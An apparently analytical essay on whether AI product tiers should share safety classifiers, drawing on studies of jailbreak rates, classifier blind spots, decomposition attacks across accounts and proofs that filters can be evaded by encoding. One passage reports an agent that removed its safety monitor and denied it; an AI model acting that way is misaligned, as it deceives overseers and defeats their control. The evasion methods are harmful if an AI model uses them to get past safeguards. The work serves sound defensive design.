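*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open model Pixtral-12B gave harmful replies to 60% of a set of harmful requests. One safety classifier reduced this to 2%. Two others, which could not read the type of input that carried the requests, left it at 59% and 61%. A good classifier can therefore prevent nearly all of a permissive model's harmful replies, but nothing else stops a harmful request that the classifier cannot read.

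Alotaibi and Ahmed put an 8-billion-parameter guard model in front of Vicuna-7B, which has weak refusals, and Llama-2-7B, which has strong ones. Under one kind of attack, the success rate fell from 74% to 3% for Vicuna and from 15% to 1% for Llama-2. Under a second kind, Vicuna's rate fell only from 22% to 19%. A developer who tested only the first kind might wrongly conclude that the guard could replace Vicuna's refusals.

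A developer can also mistakenly credit a classifier with refusals that came from the model. Zhang and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of refusal by counting the fixed message that a classifier inserts when it blocks something. In one test with 100 harmful requests, a system with one classifier refused all 100, and the classifier blocked 99 of them. A system with a different classifier refused 91, but all 91 refusals came from the model. If the developer of the second system had made the model more permissive, almost all of the system's protection would have disappeared.

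A request that gets past a shared input classifier on one tier gets past it on every tier. Trained refusals that differ between tiers are a nuisance for users, but they mean some tiers may still refuse a request the classifier missed.

### Do the two layers fail on the same requests?

A harmful request gets an answer only if both the classifier and the model let it through. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how often this happens using 647 harmful requests and Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google. He wrote each request in three wordings with the same intent, and set every classifier to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. He counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once in eight tries, so the figures are higher than they would be for a single try.

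These are approximate counts for Qwen3Guard on the wording that the model answered most often, calculated from Karne's rates:

| | Model refuses | Model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks | 169 | 88 | 257 |
| Classifier lets through | 138 | 252 | 390 |
| Total | 307 | 340 | 647 |

Only the 252 requests that the classifier let through and the model answered cause harm. The classifier missed 390 requests in total and the model answered 340, which is consistent with an overlap anywhere from 83 to 340. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the overlap would be about 205. It was larger because the classifier caught 55% of the requests that the model refused, but only 26% of those that the model answered.

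A classifier that catches more harmful requests overall can therefore protect users less. On the same wording, a probe flagged 45% of all requests, compared with Qwen3Guard's 40%. But the probe caught only 22% of the requests the model answered, so more harmful requests got answers with the probe than with Qwen3Guard.

All seven classifiers Karne tested had this weakness to some degree. Their catch rates were 1.1 to 6.4 times as high for requests the model refused as for requests it answered. The earlier result for Llama-3 behind Llama Guard was similar, but Vicuna showed the opposite pattern.

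Karne's rates also give an estimate of what would happen if the model had no refusals and answered everything the classifier let through. The table shows how many of the 647 requests would get an answer:

| Wording | Model alone | Qwen3Guard alone | Model and Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard alone | Model and gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers most | 340 | 390 | 252 | 266 | 153 |
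| Intermediate | 71 | 72 | 22 | 169 | 43 |
| Model answers least | 12 | 8 | 3 | 154 | 7 |

The trained refusals are worth keeping, even though they overlap substantially with the classifiers. With either classifier, removing them would increase the number of answers on the first wording by more than half. On the last wording, gpt-oss-safeguard alone would let through about 154 requests, and the model refuses all but 7 of those.

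Karne traces much of the overlap to a feature of the wording that the model and the classifiers both treat as a sign of harm. When the wording changed but the intent did not, internal measures of harm changed in both Gemma and Qwen3Guard. This would explain why adding a second classifier helped little. The best single classifier let through 153 of the 344 requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another. Karne tested all 21 pairs of classifiers, keeping false positives at 1%. Blocking a request when either classifier flagged it never beat the best single classifier, and averaging the two scores did so for only one pair, which let through 133.

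Retraining the classifier worked better. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on several wordings of harmful and harmless requests, which raised the share of answered requests it caught from 24% to 89% on requests it had not been trained on. But it also blocked 9.4% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming words (like the question about killing a Python process), up from 0.4%. Another version blocked 4.8% of these prompts and caught 88% of the answered requests.

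Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how strongly the failures of seven safeguards were correlated. For comparison, they ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards and measured how far the two runs succeeded on the same requests. No pair of safeguards had failures clearly more correlated than those two runs. Most of the correlation arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. Two safeguards that work differently can therefore fail on the same requests, so the developer has to test the assembled system.

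This applies to over-refusal too. Based on the results for each of their seven safeguards separately, Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the combined system to reject 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but it rejected 83%.

### When the classifier does not work as intended

Even when a classifier correctly flags a reply, the software around it can let harmful text through. In the 2025 contest, one participant seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues discovered that the surrounding software had let through up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 English words, after the output classifier flagged the reply. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this bug, and it would have affected every tier that shared the software.

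The developer also has to decide what happens when the classifier returns no verdict. PolicyGuard blocks the prompt if the classifier takes longer than ten seconds, produces unreadable output or cannot be reached. Park and colleagues argue that a password leak cannot be undone, while a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences a programmer.

A filter that blocks on every error can still block safe prompts. PolicyGuard's median check took 0.67 seconds, but about 5% of checks took longer than 2.4 seconds, so a 2.4-second time limit would have blocked those prompts just for being slow to check. About 10% of the verdicts were also in the wrong format, and the filter could use them only because Park and colleagues had written a second way to read them.

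An older version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the documentation for its Azure OpenAI Service, describes the opposite choice. If the filter was down or too slow, the service completed the request without filtering and put an error message in the response. The customer's software could look for that message and withhold the reply.

Letting requests through during a classifier outage keeps the product running, and this is reasonable if the tiers have refusals of their own. Users would see the old differences between tiers until the classifier came back. Permissive tiers would have no protection during an outage, so the product has to block every request on all tiers until the classifier works again.

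As a compromise, the developer can block only dangerous topics during a classifier outage. But the classifier normally identifies the topic, so the developer needs a simple backup that runs separately, such as a small encoder.

### Weights that leave the developer's servers

A developer can enforce a classifier only on its own service. Zhang and colleagues ran open-weight models themselves for some of their tests so that no provider's filter could affect the results. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also run it without the developer's classifier.

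Trained refusals do come with the weights. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them, as the distillation experiments showed, but they still protect against someone who downloads the model and uses it unchanged. A developer that sells its large tier as a service and releases its small tier for download could make the large model permissive, but making the small one permissive too would leave it with almost no protection.

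### Which rules to leave to the classifier alone

Rules specific to one company or product, such as PolicyGuard's, are the best candidates for enforcement by a classifier alone. General safety training does not teach a model which documents a particular company considers secret, so the model has few trained refusals to lose.

Milder content rules, such as those on swearing or violent fiction, are also reasonable candidates for a shared classifier. Overcautious tiers annoy users, and a single reply that the classifier misses does little damage. A developer could train all tiers to be permissive and use the classifier to apply the stricter rules that some products need.

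Making models more permissive also changes the replies that the classifier has to judge. Feng and colleagues point out that developers often build training data for reply classifiers with models that refuse harmful requests. A permissive tier would comply with more of these requests, so the developer should retrain or at least retest the classifier on that tier's replies.

For content where a single answer could contribute to serious harm, such as help with weapons, the developer should normally keep both the classifier and the model's own refusals. An exception is a task that vetted customers need and the public should not have, because the same model cannot refuse the public and help those customers without some outside signal. The classifier can then block alone if the weights stay on the developer's servers, the product blocks requests when an error occurs, and the developer has tested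 the classifier with a model that complies, since a model that refuses would hide many of the classifier's misses.

A classifier is a poor replacement where the right response depends on context, because it can only allow or block. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) found that two classifiers improved somewhat on a model's own refusals, but one kind of attack still succeeded more than half the time. One of the classifiers also noticeably increased refusals of harmless prompts. The paper suggests using a classifier's flag to make the model examine the user's intent before it replies. The model still decides how to answer, so this works only if each tier keeps some judgment of its own.

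## Which behaviors can a classifier not enforce?

A classifier reads text and either allows or blocks it. It can therefore enforce a rule only if the text shows the breach and blocking the text prevents it. Many behaviors developers want from a model, such as honest answers and useful warnings, do not meet these conditions, so a shared classifier cannot make tiers alike in these respects.

### Three questions to ask about a rule

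A developer can test a rule with three questions:

1. Is the rule a prohibition? A block can keep a forbidden sentence from the user, but it cannot add a sentence that should have been there.
2. Does a breach show in the text that the classifier reads? Some breaches are patterns across many conversations, and others happen when a program acts on the text.
3. Is the text enough to recognize the breach? Sometimes the verdict depends on a fact from elsewhere, such as who is asking.

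If all three answers are yes, a classifier can enforce the rule, and better training can reduce its mistakes. If the text lacks the necessary information, training cannot help, because the classifier cannot distinguish identical texts. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question, and ten of them intend harm. Blocking the question stops all ten but also turns away 990 innocent people, while allowing it stops nobody. Blocking it at random 30% of the time would stop about three of the ten and turn away about 297 of the others. Without more information, the classifier's catch rate on this question will always equal its false positive rate.

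### The test applied to OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, the company reorganized it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The table applies the three questions to one or two rules under each value. Most of the rules come from summaries in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

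| Value | Example of a rule | Prohibition? | Breach shows in the text? | Text is enough to judge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm minimization | Give no help with making biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Harm minimization | Account for the foreseeable consequences of actions | No | Often not | No |
| Faithfulness to human intent | Follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter | No | Sometimes | No |
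| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what the model knows and is unsure of | Partly | Not always | No |
| Human agency | Warn users about a bad decision, then let them make it | No | Usually | Sometimes |
| Care | Do work that people can rely on | No | Not always | No |

Only the weapons rule does well on all three questions. It is one of the "red lines" in OpenAI's previous *Model Spec* (2025), and Mowshowitz found the red lines unchanged. A rule against exposing private information falls in between. A classifier can detect a phone number in a reply, but it may not be able to tell whether the number belongs to a shop or to someone in hiding.

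According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, the Spec also contains commitments about the intent behind training and the limits on deployment. A classifier cannot enforce these because they are not about the model's replies.

Training is the main way to teach a model the rules that a classifier cannot enforce, but it works imperfectly. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Even if a developer trains each tier on the same document, the tiers may fall short of it in different ways.

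### Duties to say something

Suppose someone asks how long a sleeping pill takes to work and adds that they no longer want to live. A good reply responds to the second part and gives a crisis line number. The large tier does this, but the small tier answers only the question about the pill. An exchange classifier could detect the omission from the text alone, but blocking the reply would not help because the user would get a notice instead of support.

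Whenever an input classifier detects a risk of suicide, the product can attach a fixed message with the crisis line's number instead of blocking. Every tier then gives the same number in the same situations. This works well for duties that a standard sentence can fulfill.

A shared classifier works badly for warnings that depend on the request. In one example from the Spec, quoted by Mowshowitz, a user might later regret sending an angry email. GPT can raise that possibility but has to leave the decision to the user. A fixed warning on every email would soon annoy people. A useful warning has to address what the email says and who will read it, so a model has to write it.

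The developer can ask for such warnings in the system prompt, the instructions that a product places before each conversation. All tiers can share one system prompt, although a weaker tier may follow it less reliably. The product can also have a second model rewrite replies that lack a warning, but this delays those replies.

### Partial help and safe completions

Some requests deserve part of an answer, which neither a block nor a plain refusal provides. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two questions about igniting fireworks from a distance. Both ask for the same technical details, but one sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI had trained o3 either to comply or to refuse, and it answered the neutral version in full and refused the other. GPT-5 withheld the details even for the neutral version, but referred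 the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method it calls safe completion, which rewards a model for helping as much as the safety policy allows. The training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a prompt together with the written policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and replies in one of three ways:

- It answers directly if the request is harmless.
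- It gives general guidance without operational detail if the policy restricts the topic but does not ban it.
- It refuses, with a short reason and some alternatives, if it cannot safely help with any part of the request.

A judge model with access to the policy discards unsafe replies. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining chains of thought and replies from the prompt without the policy.

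The second stage is reinforcement learning with this reward:

r = h × s

Here h is a helpfulness score and s is a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A reply can earn a high h by doing the task or by supporting the user's underlying goal in another way. Serious violations get an s of 0, and minor ones get something in between. These invented scores show what the formula favors for a borderline request:

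| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General guidance with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| General guidance | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Multiplying the scores stops a model from making up for danger with usefulness. If the reward were the sum h + s, full operational detail would earn 1.0 and a bare refusal would earn 1.1, so the model would have little reason to prefer the refusal.

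Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models that differed only in their safety training. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and another reasoning model graded the replies. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on the rest, with a small drop in safety on malicious prompts about illegal activity. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness than the other model's, on a four-point scale.

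Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, and 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. The main gain in this controlled test was therefore in helpfulness.

The gains were larger from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer on dual-use prompts and 10 points safer on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe replies had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 is a more capable model with different training data, so safe completion may account for only part of these differences.

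The method may not make tiers alike. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it suits stronger models especially well. Giving partial help requires judging how much detail is too much, and a small tier may be worse at this. Two tiers could then apply the same prohibitions while one explains the permitted part well and the other barely addresses it. A classifier can block a reply that gives too much detail, but it cannot improve one that gives too little.

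The classifier's placement also matters, because an input classifier that blocks a borderline prompt prevents the model from writing a safe partial answer.

Later work has also tried to improve refusals without changing which requests a model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers these refusals toward an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Routing sensitive conversations to a stronger model

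OpenAI's safety router chooses a model instead of blocking a request. When a conversation shows signs of distress, the router can send the next message to a reasoning model. Routing can help meet duties that blocking cannot, because the reasoning model can offer support, ask a question or suggest a crisis line.

Routing can make tiers more consistent because the same model answers the difficult messages for all of them. Suppose the small tier handles 70% of such messages well, the large tier 90% and the reasoning model 95%. If the router recognizes 80% of the messages, the results are:

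- Small tier: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%
- Large tier: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 90% = 94%

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 4. It remains unchanged for the messages that the router fails to recognize.

A false alarm usually does less harm in a system that switches models than in one that blocks, because the user still gets an answer, though perhaps a slower one. The developer can therefore set a lower threshold and catch more conversations. But a lower threshold also means more switches, which users protested against in 2025. With a notice at each switch, users would at least know why the tone had changed.

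### Honesty, flattery and even-handedness

A classifier that reads only the reply cannot verify a claim such as "The museum opens at nine" because it doesn't have the museum's opening hours. A search tool can give the model such facts before it answers, which helps every tier that uses the tool, but many claims have no convenient source to check.

Honesty about uncertainty is even harder to enforce, because it has to be judged across many replies. Suppose each tier writes "I'm certain" in 100 replies, and the large tier is right in 95 of them but the small tier in only 70. The small tier is badly calibrated, but no single reply shows this. A classifier that blocked the phrase on the small tier would remove 70 correct answers along with 30 wrong ones. The developer has to train the small tier to express more doubt, or to express it in the right places.

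Flattery also looks harmless in a single reply. "Your business plan is excellent" may be accurate, and only someone who can judge the plan can tell. OpenAI's rules prohibit excessive flattery, but an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *SpecEval* (2025) gives this as an example of a model's behavior departing from its developer's rules.

A developer can detect flattery by sending a tier the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a competitor's. If the tier rates the plan 9 out of 10 the first time and 6 the second, it is adjusting its opinion to the user. Neither rating breaks a rule on its own, so a classifier that checks one reply at a time would miss this, and the developer should instead train the tier on such pairs.

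Even-handedness has to be measured across many conversations. Under the updated Spec, GPT should approach questions objectively by default but can argue for one side if the user asks. Suppose 200 users ask a tier for an essay in favor of a tax, and another 200 ask for one against it. The tier refuses 2% of the first group and 12% of the second. The 10-point difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Yet each refusal might seem reasonable to someone who saw only that conversation, and a classifier could not undo a refusal by blocking it. The developer has to find the imbalance with matched prompts and correct it by training or, if it is small, perhaps with the system prompt.

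### Permissions that depend on who is asking

A classifier cannot reliably enforce a rule that depends on whether the user has permission. A security tester and a criminal can send identical questions about a weakness in a login page. The tester has the site owner's permission, but the contract that grants it is not part of the classifier's input. Users can describe their jobs in the prompt, but anyone can write the same description.

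The remedy is to verify users outside the conversation and pass the result to the product. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5.1, where whether a user gets an answer depends on their account rather than the text of the request.

Developers' choices create a milder form of the same problem. Constantin notes that most rules in the Spec are defaults that users and developers can change. A violent scene might break the default in a homework helper but be fine in a tool for novelists. A classifier that reads its policy at run time can handle this if the product adds the developer's settings to the classifier's input. In general, a missing fact is no longer an obstacle once the product can reliably add it to that input.

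### Harm assembled from harmless requests

Some harmful projects consist of tasks that are harmless one at a time. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who got remote jobs under false identities. They asked a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as thousands of honest applicants do. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time cannot block these requests without also blocking honest applicants.

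The developer therefore needs a monitor that keeps a single record across conversations and tiers. If each tier had its own record, someone who used the small tier to write the letters and the large one to prepare for interviews would leave only part of the evidence in each.

Even a complete record helps only if the service knows which requests belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a service cannot link every account to the person behind it. They built 91 harmful tasks that models refuse when asked directly. The tasks require 365 separate pieces of functionality in total, and they collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They then tested ten monitoring policies that were allowed to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

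Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. One policy failed even with a perfect list of what each request would provide. On types of tasks the defenses had not seen, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

Sun and colleagues also worked out mathematically when a defense is possible. If harmless users return through accounts that the service recognizes, and attackers cannot keep retrying, a monitor can treat unfamiliar accounts more strictly without bothering many harmless users. If many harmless users also arrive through unfamiliar accounts, the monitor cannot use familiarity to tell them from attackers. Once attackers can retry, the advantage disappears in both cases. In one experiment, the success rate was 47.2% for an attacker who never adapted and 99.4% for one who did.

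The suggested remedies give a service information or control that it cannot get from text. It can link accounts to real identities, make new accounts costly, or restrict what people can do with the answers. Each remedy has drawbacks. Identity checks, for example, reduce privacy and exclude some legitimate users.

The threat is also limited because the person has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, as *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) points out. Many of the people who would most need the model's help don't know this.

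### Actions by agents

An AI agent uses tools to do things such as run commands or send emails. It may be hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. Deleting a folder called "old" is harmless if the files in it are copies, but if they are the only ones, the data is lost. The user may also have approved the loss. According to Mowshowitz, users can now explicitly override the Spec's rule on controlling side effects.

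A classifier can still catch actions that are clearly harmful in the agent's log, which lists its messages, commands and results. But one trained on chats may do this very badly. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested classifiers on formats that most of them had not seen in training, including agent logs and policies supplied with the input. They then retrained the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, on 1,000 safety cases. Each case appeared in several forms, such as a prompt, a reply, a conversation and an agent's log. These are the gains in F1:

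| Test | What the classifier judges | Gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ATBench | Long logs of an agent's actions | 56.6 |
| PolicyGuardBench | Whether an agent broke a given policy | 60.5 |
| DynaBench | Whether a text broke rules supplied with it | 18.3 |

Since F1 cannot exceed 100, the original classifier must have scored below 44 on agent logs and below 40 on PolicyGuardBench. Retraining lowered its average F1 on ordinary prompts and replies by only 0.35 points.

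Specialized classifiers did well only on the tasks they were built for. AgentDoG, built for agent logs, was the best on ATBench but weaker on policies. PolicyGuard did well on policy violations but failed on ATBench. Every public classifier in the comparison had a calibration error above 30 points on at least one of the new formats. A cascade that uses such scores to choose which cases to pass on would often choose the wrong ones. A developer therefore needs to test a shared chat classifier on real agent logs before extending it to agents.

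A classifier cannot determine whether a backup of the folder exists, even with retraining. Tool permissions can limit the damage without that information. The developer can give the agent read-only access, move deleted files to a recoverable trash folder, or require a person to confirm permanent deletions. These limits apply equally to every tier because they do not depend on which model issued the command.

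Permissions can also enforce rules about delegation. Under the updated Spec, GPT should not get around a restriction by having someone or something else do what it forbids. A classifier would have to follow a chain of messages between agents to detect this, while a permission system can limit a helper agent to the rights of the agent that called it.

The same approach protects oversight. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so, as Constantin reports. To a classifier that read only the denial, it would have looked like an ordinary sentence. Whatever the agent writes, a monitor is much harder to remove if it runs where the agent has no permission to change anything.

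### Weak advice and needless refusals

When a user asks how to kill a Python process, a small tier might suggest the command `pkill python`, which can stop all of the user's Python programs, including one that has been running for three days. A larger tier might first show how to find the right process. The small tier's reply contains no forbidden content, so a safety classifier should allow it.

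To catch the mistake, a checker would have to know about as much as the larger tier. The developer could have the larger tier check every reply, but that would remove most of the reason for having a small tier, since the larger one used 20 times as much computing per request in the earlier example. It makes more sense to route requests to the larger tier when a mistake would do serious harm, for instance when they involve deleting data or taking medicine. Training can also teach the small tier to ask which process the user means.

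Blocking also cannot prevent a model's needless refusals, because it can only add refusals. However, some classifiers, such as GLiGuard, can detect refusals. If the input classifier found the prompt harmless and the tier refused it anyway, the product can send the prompt to another tier. Suppose the small tier refuses 8% of harmless requests and the large tier 2%. If their refusals are independent, only 0.16% of harmless requests to the small tier would still be refused after the retry. If the small tier refuses everything that the large tier does, the figure would be 2%. Retrying is cheaper than retraining, but each retry takes time, and the second tier may answer a harmful request that the input classifier missed and the first tier refused.

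### What the theoretical results rule out

Classifiers also have limits on the rules that pass the test. Glukhov and colleagues prove that no output filter can be perfect if the model can write its reply in any reversible code the user chooses, the user can decode it, and the filter does not know the code. They also assume that a harmful text still counts as harmful when it is encoded.

For any text the filter allows and any text it forbids, there is a code that turns the forbidden text into the allowed one. Any allowed text might therefore convey forbidden content to a user who knows the code, so a filter that must never let harm through has to block everything.

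The result covers filters that read only the output. An exchange classifier also reads the prompt, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict proof does not extend to checks that combine the prompt and the output. They also note that models make mistakes when they transform text, although tools for running code reduce these mistakes.

Their other argument concerns requests that contain programs. Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behavior is acceptable. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers. But antivirus software faces much the same problem in practice, and it still misses some malware.

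*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers input filters that use much less computing than the model and cannot look inside it. The paper concludes that, for some models and harmful prompts, no such filter can distinguish the harmful prompts from harmless ones. This result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that a computer can create quickly but can solve only after a set amount of work. The model has enough computing to solve the puzzle and uncover the request hidden in it, but the filter does not.

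The theorem shows that such models exist, not that any current model is one. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof behaves in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts, which exploited a flaw that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity.

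The theorem assumes that the model uses more computing than the classifier, which is realistic for large tiers. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) points out that models such as GPT-5 are much larger than Llama Guard 4. When tiers share a classifier, the difference in computing is greatest for the largest tier. A small tier may use no more computing than the classifier, in which case the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also does not apply to probes, which read the model's internals.

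The paper's theorem on output filters holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It concerns replies whose harm neither the model nor the filter can calculate, such as harm that appears only in the long term. The paper's example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The theorem does not apply if the harm is easy to recognize in the reply, as in instructions for making a weapon.

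### Do filters need to be perfect?

A filter can be useful without stopping every attack. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate how much a system's safeguards help. Testers try to get harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how long it takes them. The developer then estimates how many people would still attempt a harmful project if they had to spend that much extra time.

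Suppose a harmful project takes a novice ten weeks without AI and four weeks with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards adds five weeks, the project takes nine.

| Situation | Time needed | Share of would-be attackers willing to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 weeks | 10% |
| Unguarded model | 4 weeks | 40% |
| Guarded model | 9 weeks | 12% |

The unguarded model quadruples the number of attempts, while the guarded one raises it by a fifth, so the safeguards prevent most of the increase. The developer still has to decide whether the remaining increase is acceptable, which depends on how much damage one attempt could do.

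In the procedure, Clymer and colleagues supplement classifiers with trained refusals, identity checks, account bans and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Bans and identity checks matter especially because an attacker who must get a new account after every few suspicious requests loses far more time than one who can try again immediately. The developer measures this delay separately and adds it to the testers' times.

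The argument applies only to people who are trying to get past a safeguard. A user who receives flattery or a careless command from the small tier is not trying to do that, so making attacks harder does not help them.

It also depends on the testers being at least as capable as the novices they represent. Clymer and colleagues define novices as individuals with little expertise and less than $30,000. A well-funded group could do better than these novices, and attacks can suddenly become easier after release if someone publishes a method that works. The developer therefore has to keep testing and repair the safeguards, or restrict access to the model, before the estimated risk exceeds its limit. Clymer and colleagues give one month as an example of how long this response might take.

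## Should every tier have the same classifier and threshold?

The main reason to make classifiers stricter on stronger tiers is that a safeguard matters more on a tier that would save an attacker six weeks of work than on one that would save a day. The main reason to treat every tier alike is that users and auditors can then rely on one set of rules. Which reason should take priority depends on the kind of request, because only some harms require a capable model.

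### Why treat every tier alike

Using the same classifier and threshold for every tier makes a product predictable. If the product blocks a request, the support team can explain why without first finding out which tier handled it. This matters most when a router picks the tier, since the user may not know which tier's rules applied.

Sharing a classifier also makes audits simpler. A shared input classifier reads only the prompt, so one test covers every tier. A developer with four tiers, five policy categories and a separate classifier for each combination would have 20 classifiers to test.

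Using different thresholds on one classifier adds much less work than using separate classifiers, because the developer can score the test prompts once and count the errors at each threshold. The tiers' behavior also stays easy to explain, since the stricter tier blocks everything the more lenient one blocks, plus some borderline prompts. With two separately trained classifiers, each may block prompts that the other allows.

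Finally, using the same classifier and threshold on every tier gives people no reason to look for the laxest one. If the input classifier blocks a prompt on the large tier, it will also block that prompt when someone resends it to the small tier.

### Why scale safeguards with capability

The opposing view is that answering the same request is more dangerous when the model can get the details right. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5, it tested whether the model could write working exploits (programs that use a security flaw) for known flaws in the Firefox browser. Sonnet 5 and its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, both succeeded 0.0% of the time. A classifier that blocked such requests on these two models would have turned away security students without preventing any working exploits in that test.

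A simple formula puts the two considerations together:

Expected harm = N × m × u

Here N is the number of forbidden requests, m is the classifier's miss rate, and u is the chance that the model's answer is good enough to use. In this simplified example, the models never refuse on their own.

Published test results give a rough idea of how much u can differ. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports the share of multi-stage cyber challenges that three Claude models completed with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off. A pre-release Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3%, Sonnet 5.5 46.1% and Opus 5.5 67.6%. The table uses the lowest and highest of these figures as u for a small and a large tier, and the invented error rates from the earlier threshold example. Each tier is assumed to receive 1,000 forbidden requests and a million harmless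 conversations.

| Threshold | Harmless conversations blocked, each tier | Usable harmful answers, small tier | Usable harmful answers, large tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 0 | 33 | 676 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 8 | 169 |
| 0.7 | 1,000 | 3 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 2 | 34 |
| 0.3 | 20,000 | 1 | 14 |

With no classifier at all, the small tier gives half as many usable answers as the large tier does behind a threshold of 0.7.

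Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 blocks another 19,000 harmless conversations on either tier. On the large tier this prevents 54 usable answers, or one for about every 350 harmless conversations blocked. On the small tier it prevents between two and three, or one for about every 7,200. A developer might reasonably lower the threshold on the large tier but not on the small one.

The result is very different for harm that takes little skill. Suppose the small tier can write a usable threatening letter 95% of the time and the large tier 99%. If the classifier misses 10% of requests for such letters, the small tier would produce 95 usable letters per 1,000 requests and the large tier 99. That difference is too small to justify a more lenient threshold for the small tier.

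### What the calculation leaves out

The two tiers probably won't receive the same number of forbidden requests. In the example, the large tier is about 20 times as dangerous per request, so the small tier would do as much harm in total if it received 20 times as many.

People who are blocked can also change tiers. At a threshold of 0.7, the large tier's classifier blocks 900 of the 1,000 forbidden requests. Suppose all 900 people send the same words to the small tier:

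- With the same threshold, the small tier blocks all 900 again.
- With a threshold of 0.9, it lets 150 through and gives about 5 usable answers.
- With no classifier, it lets all 900 through and gives about 30.

The large tier has already given 68 usable answers. Loosening the small tier's threshold does little harm here because it raises the total only to 73. Removing the small tier's classifier does much more, raising the total to almost 100.

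An attacker can afford more attempts with a cheaper model. According to *Claude Haiku 5.5*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, Opus 5.5 costs 40 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. Forty attempts with Haiku would therefore cost about as much as one with Opus, if each used the same number of tokens. In a second test that Pogorelec describes, Haiku 5.5 used known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to run code of its choice in 4 of 410 runs, or about 1%. If every run had that chance independently, at least one of 40 runs would succeed 32% of the time. The true figure may be much lower, because all four successes could have come from one easy flaw. A developer should still measure u over many attempts, since an attacker can make many.

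A model's overall capability is a poor guide to its particular abilities. Haiku 5.5 is weaker than Opus 5 on most tests, but Anthropic found that it was better at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to use those predictions to design new ones. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while the more expensive Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. A developer who set a classifier's strictness by a model's name or price would sometimes apply the stricter setting to the model that was less capable in the relevant area.

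Capability can also change quickly within a tier. Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scored 10.3% on the same coding test, but three months later its successor was about as capable in cybersecurity as Opus 5. A threshold that suits one version of the small tier may be much too lenient for the next.

Estimates of expected harm should also exclude harm from outputs that people could easily get elsewhere. For example, blocking the exploit from the June dispute only on Fable 5 would have prevented very little harm, because Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5 and models from other companies could also produce it.

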